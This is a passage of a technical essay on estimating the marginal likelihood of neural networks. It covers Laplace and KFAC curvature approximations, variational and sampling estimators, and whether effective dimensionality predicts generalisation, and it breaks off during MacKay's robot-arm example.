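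Apart from sign, the first two terms are the training loss with weight decay, so they require no extra computation. The volume term is difficult to compute because, with a million weights, the Hessian has 10¹² entries, which take up about four terabytes, and its determinant takes more than 10¹⁷ operations.

### Shrinking the Hessian

MacKay computed this estimate for small networks in the early 1990s. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) extended it to modern networks with approximations that others had developed for optimisation and approximate inference.

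The first step replaces the Hessian by the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the logarithms always exist. For a classifier they use the generalised form

G = Σ J_jᵀ Λ_j J_j

where J_j contains the derivatives of the outputs for input j, and Λ_j is the curvature of the negative log likelihood with respect to those outputs. With two classes and a single output, Λ_j is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a network that is nearly certain of every training label has very little curvature.

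If the data set is small, one can work with JJᵀ instead of JᵀJ, because the two have the same non-zero eigenvalues. JJᵀ has one row for each pair of data point and output. With 50,000 images and ten classes, that is still 500,000 rows, so larger problems need a cruder approximation.

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of G, which treats the weights as independent. In the valley example, with two weights, nine data points and a = 1, the exact volume term is ½ ln 19 = 1.47 nats, and the diagonal version gives ½ ln 100 = 2.30. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a positive definite matrix is never larger than the product of its diagonal entries, so the diagonal version can only overstate the lost volume and understate the evidence.

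The Kronecker-factored approximation, or KFAC, keeps the correlations within each layer and drops those between layers. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the activation entering the weight times the sensitivity of the output to the unit the weight feeds. For a single data point, a layer's block of G is therefore the Kronecker product of a small matrix for the activations and a small matrix for the sensitivities. For n data points, the block is a sum of such products. KFAC replaces this sum with the Kronecker product of the summed activation matrix and the summed sensitivity matrix, divided by n.

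KFAC can underestimate or overestimate the true curvature, as an example with one weight and two data points shows. If the squared activations are 4 and 0 and the squared sensitivities are also 4 and 0, the true curvature is 16, but KFAC gives 4 × 4 / 2 = 8. If the squared sensitivities are 0 and 4 instead, the true curvature is 0, but KFAC still gives 8. The error disappears when the squared activations and squared sensitivities are uncorrelated across the data.

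A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has 10¹² entries, but the two factors have only two million between them. The eigenvalues of the block are all the products q_i w_j of the factors' eigenvalues, so the factors' 2,000 eigenvalues are enough to compute the layer's volume term.

### Training the weights and the prior together

Immer and colleagues combine MacKay's alternation between fitting the weights and updating the prior into a single run:

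1. Train the weights for some passes through the data, with the current prior precision as weight decay.
2. Compute G and its eigenvalues at the current weights.
3. Take a number of gradient steps on the prior precision, and on the noise variance if there is one, to increase the estimated evidence.
4. Return to step 1.

In their image experiments, Immer and colleagues ran steps 2 and 3 after every tenth pass, with 100 gradient steps each time. These gradient steps take little computation, because changing *a* only requires adding up the logarithms again. With KFAC, the whole procedure took about twice as long as ordinary training. It sets a separate precision for every layer, up to about 400 adjustable numbers in one network, which is too many to tune by trial and error. Strictly, the formula is valid only at a peak of the posterior, and the weights are not at one during training. They tried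 a correction for this, but it gave worse results.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 80.5% with the loop and 77.4% with weight decay chosen by cross-validation. For a residual network, the loop raised accuracy from 83.7% to 86.1%, although that baseline used settings from another paper. The loop did badly on one of eight small regression problems, predicting the resistance of yacht hulls. Its average negative test log likelihood there was 5.9 with the full Gauss–Newton matrix and 1.5 with KFAC, against 1.0 to 2.3 for the cross-validated methods, so a more accurate curvature matrix evidently doesn't guarantee a better choice of prior.

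They then ranked about 40 architectures per data set by their final evidence. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. These comparisons used a diagonal approximation, which MacKay had expected to be "no good".

A year later, *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) used the same estimate to learn symmetries. The network averages its output over randomly rotated, shifted or stretched copies of each image, and the ranges of these transformations are adjustable. Minimizing the training loss would not widen the ranges, since averaging only restricts what the network can fit. Wider ranges can still raise the evidence, because it scores predictions made before the network has seen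 all the data. A network that already treats rotated images alike can predict the label of a tilted shoe after seeing an upright one.

Learning symmetries raised a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.2% to 92.0% without validation data. On randomly rotated CIFAR-10 photographs, the method needed a tenth of the data to match the network without learned symmetries. In some runs on rescaled photographs, it learned to ignore shifts instead of changes in size. Diagonal curvature had been good enough for choosing weight decay but gave worse results for learning symmetries.

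### The method in 2025 and 2026

The loop is now a standard tool. *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth τ* (2025) describes it for a network that estimates a cosmological quantity from sky maps, and also describes the less computationally demanding option of fitting the Gaussian once after training. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) uses the estimate in hierarchical models as a differentiable approximation to the exact integral over the latent variables. It makes this claim only for cases where the posterior of those variables is roughly Gaussian.

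Much of the recent work is about predictions rather than evidence. One way to save computation is to treat only some of the weights as uncertain and fix the rest. Raha and Khare (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that this always understates the predictive variance of the full Laplace posterior, and that the error shrinks as the subset grows. If we fix the second weight in the valley example, the variance of w₁ − w₂ is 0.1 instead of 2. The volume term also falls, from 1.47 to 1.15 nats, so the sub-network approximation overstates the evidence, whereas the diagonal one understates it.

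David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaces the single Gaussian with many narrow ones placed along a path of low loss. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.013. However, David states that the method does not estimate posterior masses, so it does not give an estimate of the marginal likelihood.

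Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, add the model's own prediction to the training data and measure how the fit, the prior density and the log determinant change. In effect, this is a ratio of two evidence estimates, one with the extra point and one without. An error that multiplies both estimates by the same factor, such as ignoring a thousand equivalent peaks, cancels in this ratio, but not in a comparison between different architectures.

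### A version that ignores rescaling

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) addresses the rescaling problem from the earlier ReLU example, where the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) gave the same function with different curvature. Its formula for that network gives a best prior precision of 0.41 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second.

They tested how much this matters by training a network on Fashion-MNIST and making 20 rescaled copies with identical outputs. The copies' log evidence spanned 34,700 nats, and their best prior precision varied by a factor of 4.1. After the Laplace fit, the predicted probability of a class differed between copies by up to 0.26. They also compared networks of width 64 and 128 on CIFAR-10. Rescaling the narrow network strongly and the wide one mildly reversed their order in all 400 comparisons.

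Their remedy is to rescale every hidden unit to a standard form before computing the curvature. If s is the length of the unit's incoming weights and t that of its outgoing weights, the rule is

s^(1−c) = t^c

for some c between 0 and 1. Setting c = 0 makes every incoming length 1, c = 1 does the same for outgoing lengths, and c = ½ makes the two equal. Rescaling one unit disturbs its neighbours, so the algorithm sweeps through the network until nothing changes. With this step, the evidence of the 20 copies agreed to within 0.02 nats.

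A network trained to the peak of its posterior already has balanced weights and should not need the correction, but training often stops before that point. On a plain convolutional network that had not been rescaled, the procedure reduced the calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130, with c = ½ in all three runs. Residual networks with normalisation layers were already close to balanced in their last layer, and the procedure changed almost nothing there. The full method does not apply to networks with normalisation layers, which excludes many modern ones.

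Pal and Rai also choose c by maximising the evidence, as if each value were a different prior. I don't think this is right. Rescaling a ReLU unit never changes the function, so the same Gaussian prior on the rescaled weights gives the same distribution over functions for every c, and the exact marginal likelihood cannot depend on c. Yet their estimates for the Fashion-MNIST network range from −59,400 nats at c = 1 to −47,000 at c = 0.25. That spread of 12,400 nats is purely approximation error, and it is as large as the margin by which their corrected evidence favoured width 64 over width 128 in the CIFAR-10 test.

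### Missing peaks

The Laplace estimate covers only one peak of the posterior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) calls this a main criticism of its use for deep networks, and Lotfi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has a single weight, w. The data come from a Gaussian with mean sin(w) and variance 1, and the prior for w is uniform between −B and B. Because the sine repeats, widening the prior adds more values of w that fit the data equally well.

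Suppose there are 100 observations with an average of zero. The posterior then has a peak at every multiple of π, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

| B | Peaks inside the prior | Share of the prior's volume left, all peaks | Laplace estimate, one peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5π | 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1.5π | 3 | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| 10.5π | 21 | 8.0% | 0.38% |
| 100.5π | 201 | 8.0% | 0.04% |

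The true evidence is the same in every row, while the Laplace estimate falls in proportion to 1/B. Choosing the prior's width to maximize this estimate would therefore select the narrowest prior that still contains a peak.

Part of this problem doesn't arise in networks. Swapping hidden units or flipping their signs creates a huge number of extra peaks, but their number doesn't depend on the prior's width, and a Gaussian prior gives them all the same density. Ignoring them therefore doesn't affect the choice of a, though it does affect comparisons between architectures. A tanh network with one hidden layer of M units has M! × 2^M equivalent peaks, which adds 183 nats to the log evidence for M = 50 and 433 for M = 100. One can add these numbers by hand if the peaks don't overlap. Peaks that give different functions are harder to account for, because nobody knows how many there are or how many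 more a wider prior would add.

### Does the estimate penalise every weight?

Lotfi and colleagues also write that the Laplace estimate "highly penalizes models with many parameters". They give it in the form

ln p(D | ŵ) + ln p(ŵ) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ Σ ln(h_i + a)

where k appears explicitly. But with a Gaussian prior, ln p(ŵ) contains −(k/2) ln 2π + (k/2) ln a. The terms with 2π cancel, and the rest combines into the volume term, −½ Σ ln(1 + h_i/a). A flat direction contributes ½ ln a − ½ ln a = 0. Pal and Rai's two-weight ReLU network shows the same cancellation, with one curved and one flat direction and only the curved one left in the result.

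The statement does hold for some versions of the estimate. BIC subtracts ½ ln n for every weight, whether or not it is flat. The result also depends on k if the prior's normalising constant is left out, which is an easy mistake because training doesn't use the constant. Each flat weight then changes the estimate by ½ ln(2π/a), which adds 0.9 nats at a = 1 and subtracts 1.4 at a = 100.

Diagonal curvature is a less obvious case. Suppose the function is the average of k weights, each with prior variance k, so that its prior variance is always 1. With nine observations and noise variance 1, the exact marginal likelihood does not depend on k.

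| Weights k | Exact volume term (nats) | Diagonal version (nats) | Exact variance of the function | Variance from the diagonal Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 3.21 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 4.31 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 4.48 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The diagonal version counts the same information several times in its penalty. The excess penalty levels off here only because the prior on each weight's contribution narrows as k grows. If the function is the sum of the weights and every weight has prior variance 1, the diagonal version gives a penalty of 1.15 nats per weight, or 115 nats for a hundred weights, while the exact penalty for all hundred is 3.4 nats.

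Even with the full matrix, a weak prior can produce a heavy penalty in a large network. A million directions with h = 0.00001 add 5 nats to the penalty at a = 1, but 347,000 nats at a = 0.00001. This probably accounts for some of the penalty that Lotfi and colleagues saw in large image classifiers. The penalty would be real in a linear model, but for a network the calculation relies on the implausible assumption that the loss stays quadratic over the whole width of the prior, which at a = 0.00001 has a standard deviation of 316 for every weight.

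### The variational lower bound

Variational inference chooses a simple distribution q(w) and adjusts it to resemble the posterior. It does this by maximising

(average of ln p(D | w) over q) − KL(q, prior)

which is the earlier split into average fit and divergence, with q in place of the posterior. This quantity is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It falls short of ln p(D) by exactly the divergence of q from the posterior, so it can never be too high. The Laplace estimate has no such guarantee. For the quartic loss nw⁴ of the previous section, it finds no lost volume at all, although with 10,000 data points and a prior variance of 1 the true cost is about 2.6 nats.

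In networks, q is usually a Gaussian with independent weights, known as the mean-field approximation. When the posterior is itself Gaussian, the best such q has variance 1/(G_jj + a) for weight j, and the bound equals the diagonal Laplace estimate, so the last table applies to the variational bound too. Along the valley floor, where the data do not constrain the weights, the best q for two weights has a variance of 0.1, while the posterior has a variance of 1. With independent weights, q can be narrow across the valley only if it is also narrow along it.

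With many weights, the approximation fails differently. The variances of the individual weights return to their prior values, and so does the variance of the function (last column of the table), so the approximation loses nearly all the information in the data about the function's uncertainty. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, analyse this model for a general number of weights, with the same prior scaling. They attribute the problem to weight changes that leave the likelihood unchanged. A mean-field q cannot be wide along those directions and narrow across them, and the resulting gap in the bound disappears only when q equals the prior. Maximising the bound therefore favours ignoring the data. They also show that averaging q over all the equivalent settings recovers the exact posterior in the linear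 model. For neural networks, the corresponding gap is generally intractable.

The bound has an advantage over Laplace because it averages the loss over a region instead of relying on the curvature at one point. Lotfi and colleagues prefer it for posteriors with irregular shapes. But it still usually covers a single peak, so it misses the others, as Laplace does.

### Estimates from sampling

Sampling needs no assumption about the posterior's shape. The most direct method draws weights from the prior and averages their likelihoods. This estimate is unbiased but useless in practice. If the posterior is a thousandth as wide as the prior in each of 100 directions, about one draw in 10³⁰⁰ lands in it. Any realistic number of draws misses it, so the estimate is far too low.

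The usual remedy is to approach the posterior gradually. *Sample-efficient evidence estimation of score based priors for model selection* (2026) compares several methods that sample from the prior times the likelihood to a power β, with β rising from 0 to 1. In thermodynamic integration, one records the average log likelihood at each β and uses the identity

ln p(D) = ∫₀¹ (average of ln p(D | w) at β) dβ

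For one Gaussian direction whose best-fitting weight is zero, the average log likelihood at β is ½h/(βh + a) below its maximum. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives ½ ln(1 + h/a), the volume term. With h/a = 1,000,000, the integrand starts at 500,000 but the integral is only 6.9, so nearly all the values of β used in the numerical integration must be close to zero.

Annealed importance sampling moves each draw from the prior along the same path and multiplies the likelihood ratios it collects. Sequential Monte Carlo also discards draws that get stuck in poor regions and duplicates the better ones. Both can find several peaks, but their estimates are usually too low if they miss one that matters. Lotfi and colleagues cite a method by Grosse and others that gives both an upper and a lower bound, which at least shows the size of the error. In 2022 they knew of no successful use of sampling to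 estimate and optimise the evidence of networks with millions of weights. The methods typically need gradients over the full data set, and most do not show how the evidence changes with a. Nested sampling, which works inwards from the prior through ever smaller volumes, also takes a lot of computation.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, directly estimate the volume of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour changes by less than a fixed amount. They move away from the trained weights in random directions and record the distance r at which the behaviour has changed by that amount. The volume is proportional to the average of r^k, where k is the number of weights. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average, so the average depends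 on directions that random sampling almost never finds. They report that this estimator is unbiased but typically gives a value millions of orders of magnitude too small.

They improve it by sampling flat directions more often, using gradient information the optimiser has already stored, and correcting for the extra draws. Because the estimator is never negative and is correct on average, it has at most a one in a thousand chance of being a thousand times too high. The largest of several estimates is therefore usually the most accurate. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a network drawn from the initial distribution has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving nearly the same as the trained one. That is nearly 12 decimal digits for each of the roughly 31 million weights, more than a single-precision number can store. Either the trained weights lie far out in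 the tails of the initial distribution, or the estimate is still much too low.

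## Effective dimensionality as a predictor of test error

Effective dimensionality uses the same eigenvalues as the volume term but is easier to estimate, because it hardly depends on the exact steepness of the steepest directions. Maddox and colleagues proposed using it to choose between trained networks that have the same parametrisation and fit the training data about equally well. They would pick the one with the lowest γ, even if it has the most weights.

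### Why a low γ might help

The argument that effective dimensionality, γ, predicts test error rests on the premises that γ counts the directions in weight space that a fitted network uses, that a network using fewer directions gives a shorter description of the data, and that shorter descriptions generalise better.

γ counts the directions that the training data determine, but a network can also use directions that the data left undetermined, as the valley with separate inputs showed. In a classifier, curvature also depends on confidence. Suppose a two-class network gives every correct training label a probability of 0.9. Multiplying its last layer by 3.14 raises that probability to 0.999 without changing how the network classifies any input. The eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix nevertheless fall by a factor of between 9 and 90, so γ falls too.

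We can see the link to description length by imagining that we send someone the trained weights, writing each weight only as precisely as the loss requires. A flat direction needs no digits, and a determined one needs about ½ ln(1 + h/a) nats. The length of the message therefore depends on the volume term, while γ is roughly the number of directions that need any digits, so the two can rank networks in opposite orders. Maddox and colleagues reason that a lower γ goes with a smaller determinant and so a larger Occam factor. This is likely for similar networks but not guaranteed.

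The claim that short descriptions generalise has a simple proof. At most 2^b networks have a description of b bits. A network that misclassifies a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of at most e^(−εn) of classifying n random training examples correctly. The probability that any of the 2^b networks is that bad and still fits the data is therefore at most

2^b × e^(−εn)

which is tiny once ε is noticeably above 0.69b/n. With 50,000 examples and 10,000 bits, the error rate is almost certainly below 14%, provided we chose the code before seeing the data. But this is only an upper limit, so a network with a longer description may predict just as well. Nor does the bound on test error by Muta and Imaizumi help, because it uses λ, and a low γ does not imply a low λ.

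### Double descent

The main evidence for the rule comes from double descent. In the classical account, test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In many experiments, the error falls again once the model is more than large enough to fit every training example. The term dates from 2019, but physicists described the effect around 1989.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak to sensitivity to noise. A model with just enough freedom to fit the sample must follow every noisy observation, so a small change in the data can change its predictions greatly. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training may select a smoother fit. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent started near zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights.

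Double descent is less common in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that early stopping can remove it and that scaling studies of language models generally don't show it. It also depends on measuring a model's size by its number of weights, a practice Maddox and colleagues want to replace. They argue that, once the training loss is near zero, wider networks have lower effective dimensionality γ as well as lower test loss.

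Their explanation is that flat regions take up a larger share of weight space as networks grow, so training is more likely to end in one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) calls this the volume hypothesis and distinguishes it from the claim that flat solutions generalise. According to the paper, flat solutions found with little data could plausibly generalise badly.

### In a linear model, γ does not fall

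Maddox and colleagues first demonstrate the pattern in a linear model. They draw 200 outcomes y from a Gaussian with variance 1 and create 20 informative features, each equal to y plus noise of variance 1. All other features are noise. An optimal combination of the 20 informative features would predict y with a mean squared error of about 0.05. As they add noise features, the test error shows double descent, and they report that γ mirrors it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) repeats the claim and explains that, with more features than data points, the signal spreads over more weights, so each weight is less determined.

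This cannot be right for γ as they define it, if the prior, the noise level and the scale of the features stay fixed. The non-zero eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are also those of ΦΦᵀ, which is a sum with one term per feature:

ΦΦᵀ = φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + … + φ_kφ_kᵀ

Here φ_j lists the values of feature j at the training inputs. A new feature adds a term with no negative eigenvalues, so neither the existing eigenvalues nor γ can decrease. Individual weights may be less certain in the larger model, but the data constrain the directions they determine at least as well as before.

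The table gives approximate values for a simplified version with 200 data points, where every feature is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and a and the noise variance are both 1. The last column is the expected extra test error of plain least squares, with the smallest weights chosen when several settings fit the data exactly.

| Features k | γ | Non-zero directions minus γ | Extra test error from fitted noise |
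|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 186.3 | 13.7 | infinite |
| 400 | 199.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 199.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

γ rises throughout, while the gap between γ and the number of non-zero directions peaks where the test error does. That gap is the effective dimensionality of the inverse Hessian, and perhaps it is what the published figure shows.

The extra test error is the sum of 1/h over the non-zero directions, so most of it comes from directions that the data determine only weakly. Near k = n there are many of these, and least squares fits large, noisy weights along them. The extra error at the training inputs, however, is σ²γ/n, which has no peak.

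In a neural network, the features and the curvature both depend on the trained weights, so γ can fall as the network grows. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does and whether test error falls with it.

### The CIFAR-100 experiments

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18s, a standard type of image classifier, at many widths on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data with a weight decay of 0.0001. They estimated γ from about 100 leading eigenvalues of the Hessian, computed on the training data alone. With the original labels, double descent appeared in the test loss but not in the test error (the share of photographs misclassified). They corrupted 20% of the labels to produce it in the test error too.

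They also varied width and depth together in a plain convolutional network. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data well but had a high γ and a high test loss, while deeper networks had lower values of both. Networks with the same number of weights could differ considerably in test loss.

For networks with a training loss below 0.1, they correlated γ and several alternative measures with test loss, test error and the gap between training and test performance. One alternative was path-norm, the square root of the network's summed outputs when every weight is squared and every input is one. The table compares γ with the logarithm of path-norm.

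| Networks | Test loss: γ | Test loss: log path-norm | Test error: γ | Test error: log path-norm | Gap: γ | Gap: log path-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18s, varying width | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The same, 20% of labels corrupted | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Convolutional networks, varying width and depth | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

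Log path-norm has the higher correlation in six of the nine comparisons, including all three with corrupted labels. Maddox and colleagues reply that log path-norm doesn't explain why a network should generalise and is very sensitive to the details of the experiment. They took the logarithm only after the raw path-norm had done poorly (a correlation of 0.56 with test loss for the ResNet18s), so log path-norm also had the advantage of hindsight.

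Later work supports the claim that path-norm is sensitive to training choices. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with different optimisers. With the smallest training sets, path-norm was about 100,000 under gradient descent with momentum and about 0.1 under Adam at the same learning rate, but test error barely differed. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised path-norm above 100,000. A measure this sensitive might rank networks well when they share a training recipe but be useless for comparing networks trained with different recipes.

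### How much a correlation of 0.94 shows

The ResNet18s differ only in width. Once they fit the training data, their test loss falls fairly steadily as they get wider, so anything that changes steadily with width will correlate strongly with test loss. One of the rival measures, based on how much random noise the weights tolerate, has a correlation of −0.84 with test loss. It grows with width because the same noise per weight moves a larger network further. The correlation of test loss with width itself would have been a useful control. The convolutional networks are a harder test because two things vary, but they are still closely related and trained in the same way.

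Some cut-off on training loss is necessary, because a network that has learned nothing can have a low γ and a high test loss. But a cut-off of 0.1 is loose. In a two-class network, the factor p(1 − p) in the curvature is 86 times smaller at a loss of 0.001 per example than at 0.1. If wider networks reach a lower training loss, part of the fall in γ may reflect only their greater confidence.

An estimate that uses only 100 eigenvalues also cannot exceed 100. If a network with 11 million weights had a tail of eigenvalues that fell as 1/i, like the language model's, and its hundredth eigenvalue were ten times the constant in γ, its γ would be about 9,300. The first hundred directions would supply 95 of that. The truncated sum could still rank networks correctly, but it would no longer give the number of determined directions.

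The constant a raises a similar problem. Under the usual convention, a weight decay of 0.0001 with 50,000 examples corresponds to a = 5, or a prior variance of 0.2. Maddox and colleagues give the variance as roughly 1,000, which would make a about 0.001. A direction with a summed curvature of 0.5 contributes 0.09 to γ if a is 5 and 0.998 if a is 0.001.

They did check smaller networks for which they could compute every eigenvalue. These were trained on 3,000 points to separate two spirals, and the largest had about 6,000 weights. As the networks got deeper, test loss and γ both went through a double descent, averaged over 25 random data sets, but neither did when the width varied instead. This agreement makes truncation less likely to be the whole explanation, although the problem is far simpler than classifying photographs.

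### The best evidence for γ

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, give γ a better theoretical basis and test it on a wider range of networks. They start from a classical result, the Takeuchi information criterion. With weak weight decay and enough data, the expected gap between test and training loss is approximately

(1/n) × trace of C(H + aI)⁻¹

In this formula, H is the sum of the Hessians of the loss over n examples, and C is the sum of ggᵀ over the same examples, where g is the gradient of the loss on one example. C equals H if the network is calibrated (its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies) and its errors are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. The gap is then γ/n. This agrees with the linear model, where the gap in squared error was 2σ²γ/n, because dividing by 2σ² converts squared error into log loss.

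For uncalibrated networks, they observe that C is roughly proportional to H, so the gap becomes αγ/n. The factor α is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by the average uncertainty the network assigns to them. For example, a two-class network might always give its predicted label a probability of 0.99 and be right on every training example but only 90% of test examples. Its α would be 0.01 on the training data and 9.9 on the test data. Computing γ from the training set would then understate the gap tenfold, and this error could not be detected from the training set.

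They trained three small architectures on three image data sets, varying the amount of data, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels to keep the matrices manageable. They measured how well each measure agreed with the gap using Kendall's τ, which can be converted into the share of network pairs that a measure ranks correctly.

| Measure, from training data | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
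|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.84 | 92% |
| Volume term | 0.82 | 91% |
| γ with KFAC | 0.78 | 89% |
| γ with diagonal curvature | 0.68 | 84% |
| Trace (sum of eigenvalues) | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

This is the strongest evidence for γ itself. It also suggests that γ and the volume term usually agree in practice, though they can disagree. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, report that a trace-based measure works well in convolutional networks, but the trace did poorly here.

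The comparison is somewhat biased against the trace, however. The experiments varied weight decay widely, from a = 0.01 to 100,000, and a appears in both γ and the volume term but not in the trace or the largest eigenvalue. Strong weight decay reduces the gap and also reduces γ by definition, so the variation in weight decay may account for some of the high correlation. Comparing networks with the same weight decay would show how much the curvature adds.

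A network can also have a small gap and a large test error. With a at 100,000, it may barely learn anything, and its training and test losses will be about equally bad. Choosing the lowest γ makes sense only among networks with similar training loss, as Maddox and colleagues say. But they also want that loss to be near zero. Shoham and colleagues found that γ predicted the gap less well as overfitting increased, so the rule applies mainly where the theory behind it is least reliable.

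### Sharper networks that predict better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, provide the strongest experimental evidence against curvature as a guide to test error. They trained image classifiers with and without three common methods for improving generalisation: weight decay, data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM, which trains towards weights whose neighbours also have low loss). For each of ten random seeds, every version started from the same weights and was trained on the data in the same order. Their sharpness measures were designed to be unaffected by rescaling the layers.

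These are the averages for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Larger values mean greater sharpness in both of the last two columns, even though the name of the final measure suggests otherwise.

| Training | Test accuracy | Train–test gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
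| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

Test accuracy and sharpness rise together, so choosing the flattest network would mean choosing the least accurate one. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Even SAM, a method designed to find flat solutions, found sharper ones by these measures.

However, the networks did not fit the training data equally well. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of 100% for plain training but only 97.7% for augmentation with SAM. The Fisher–Rao norm also contains the gradient of the loss, which vanishes as the probabilities a network assigns to its training labels approach 1. Plain training allows these probabilities to get very close to 1, so the network will look flat whether or not it generalises. Among the networks trained without these methods, Mason-Williams and colleagues found a strong association between flatness and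 a small gap. Their results refute the use of flatness to compare networks trained by different methods, but leave open whether γ predicts test error among networks with the same training loss.

In a smaller experiment, they trained networks to separate two concentric circles of points and moved the circles closer together. Sharpness increased as the gap narrowed, even though every network classified all the test points correctly. Evidently, a problem that needs a more precise boundary can also need more precise weights, without any overfitting. A higher γ on one data set than on another therefore doesn't show that a network generalises worse on the first.

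### Which part of the spectrum matters

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study training with learning rates so large that the weights never settle at one point. A gradient step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector by |1 − ηh|, where η is the learning rate and h here is the curvature of the average loss. To compute their "sharpness dimension", they add the logarithms of these factors, largest first, and measure how many directions they can include before the total turns negative.

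GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, was trained from scratch with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay. Under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the largest eigenvalue had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so sharper models tended to generalise better. The sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the gap across optimisers.

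This supports using the whole spectrum, but it doesn't support γ. Suppose four directions have ηh of 2.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The factors are 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the sharpness dimension is about 3.6. If the second direction also becomes flat, the sharpness dimension rises to 4, while γ falls. Tuci and colleagues would then expect a wider gap, and Maddox and colleagues would expect a narrower one.

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) comes closest to holding the training loss fixed. It measures sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, the trace and a truncated log determinant. When only the batch size varied, the training losses of a wide residual network agreed to within about 12% on average, and sharper networks had larger gaps, as the flatness argument predicts. This relation did not hold across different optimisers, where the sharpness measures mostly ranked the networks by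 training loss, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.97 in magnitude, and a lower training loss tended to go with a larger gap. A comparison of 20 random seeds found no correlation, but their test errors differed by less than the sampling error of the test set, so there was almost nothing to predict. A comparison of this kind using γ, at matched training loss and with the constant fixed in advance, would test the rule much better than another set of networks that differ only in width.

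## Whether the marginal likelihood selects the network that generalises best

Unlike γ, the marginal likelihood, or evidence, includes the fit to the data. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay tested whether the evidence identifies the networks that predict best. The first results were mixed, and researchers still disagree about what it means when the evidence fails to identify them.

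### MacKay's robot arm

The task was to predict the position of the end of a robot arm from the angles of its two joints, so each network had two inputs and two outputs. MacKay used 200 noisy training pairs and trained about 100 networks with different numbers of hidden units. The evidence was highest for networks with 10 to 12 hidden units, which have 52 to 62 weights.

Two hundred pairs contain 400 observed numbers, so the linear model's rule, misfit = n − γ, predicts a misfit of 400 − γ. As predicted, the misfit fell by about one unit for each additional well-determined weight. Fitting noise alone would reduce the misfit by the same amount, so this part of the improvement on the training data did not help predict new data.

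However, several networks with poor evidence predicted new positions well. MacKay traced this to the prior, which gave every weight in the network the same variance. There is no reason for one variance to suit both layers. For example, measuring the arm's position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the output weights by 100 and leaves the input weights unchanged.

A shared variance can ruin the evidence without harming the predictions. Suppose the data firmly determine 20 weights of typical size 0.1 in one layer and 20 of typical size 10 in the other. With separate prior variances, the best values are 0.01 and 100. With a single variance, the best value is their average, about 50, which is far too wide for the small weights. The log evidence is then lower by

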